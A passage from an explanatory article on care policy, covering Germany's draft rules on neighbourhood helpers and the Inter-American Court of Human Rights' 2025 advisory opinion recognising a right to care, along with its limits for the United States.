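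Neighbours with spare time could fill some of these gaps. Germany's June draft would have let care insurers approve neighbourhood helpers. It would also have raised the monthly budget for everyday support from €131 to as much as €175 for people at care grade 2 or above. This budget pays for company and help with shopping, but someone who needs help in the bathroom every morning needs a carer who comes reliably.

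### A right to care

In August 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2025) published an advisory opinion, requested by Argentina, that recognized a human right to care. It was the first international court to do so, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Right to Care and Disability in Latin America*. The right covers receiving care, giving it and caring for oneself, and includes having the "time, space and resources" to do so.

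The court said that paid carers should have the same rights as other workers, and that unpaid carers should gradually receive minimum social security guarantees. Governments should also counter the stereotypes that leave women doing three times as much unpaid care as men. For disabled people, the court said that care must be based on the support they need and respect their autonomy. That could favour a cash budget over a fixed service, because the person can then choose who helps them.

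The opinion is compatible with all three of Fraser's models, because a government could meet much of it with nurseries, allowances or shorter hours. The opinion does not set an amount for any of these. Its practical value will depend on whether courts and legislatures in Latin America use it to require specific benefits, such as a pension credit for a woman who spent ten years looking after her father. American carers are unlikely to gain much from it, because the United States has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, the treaty the opinion mainly relies on.
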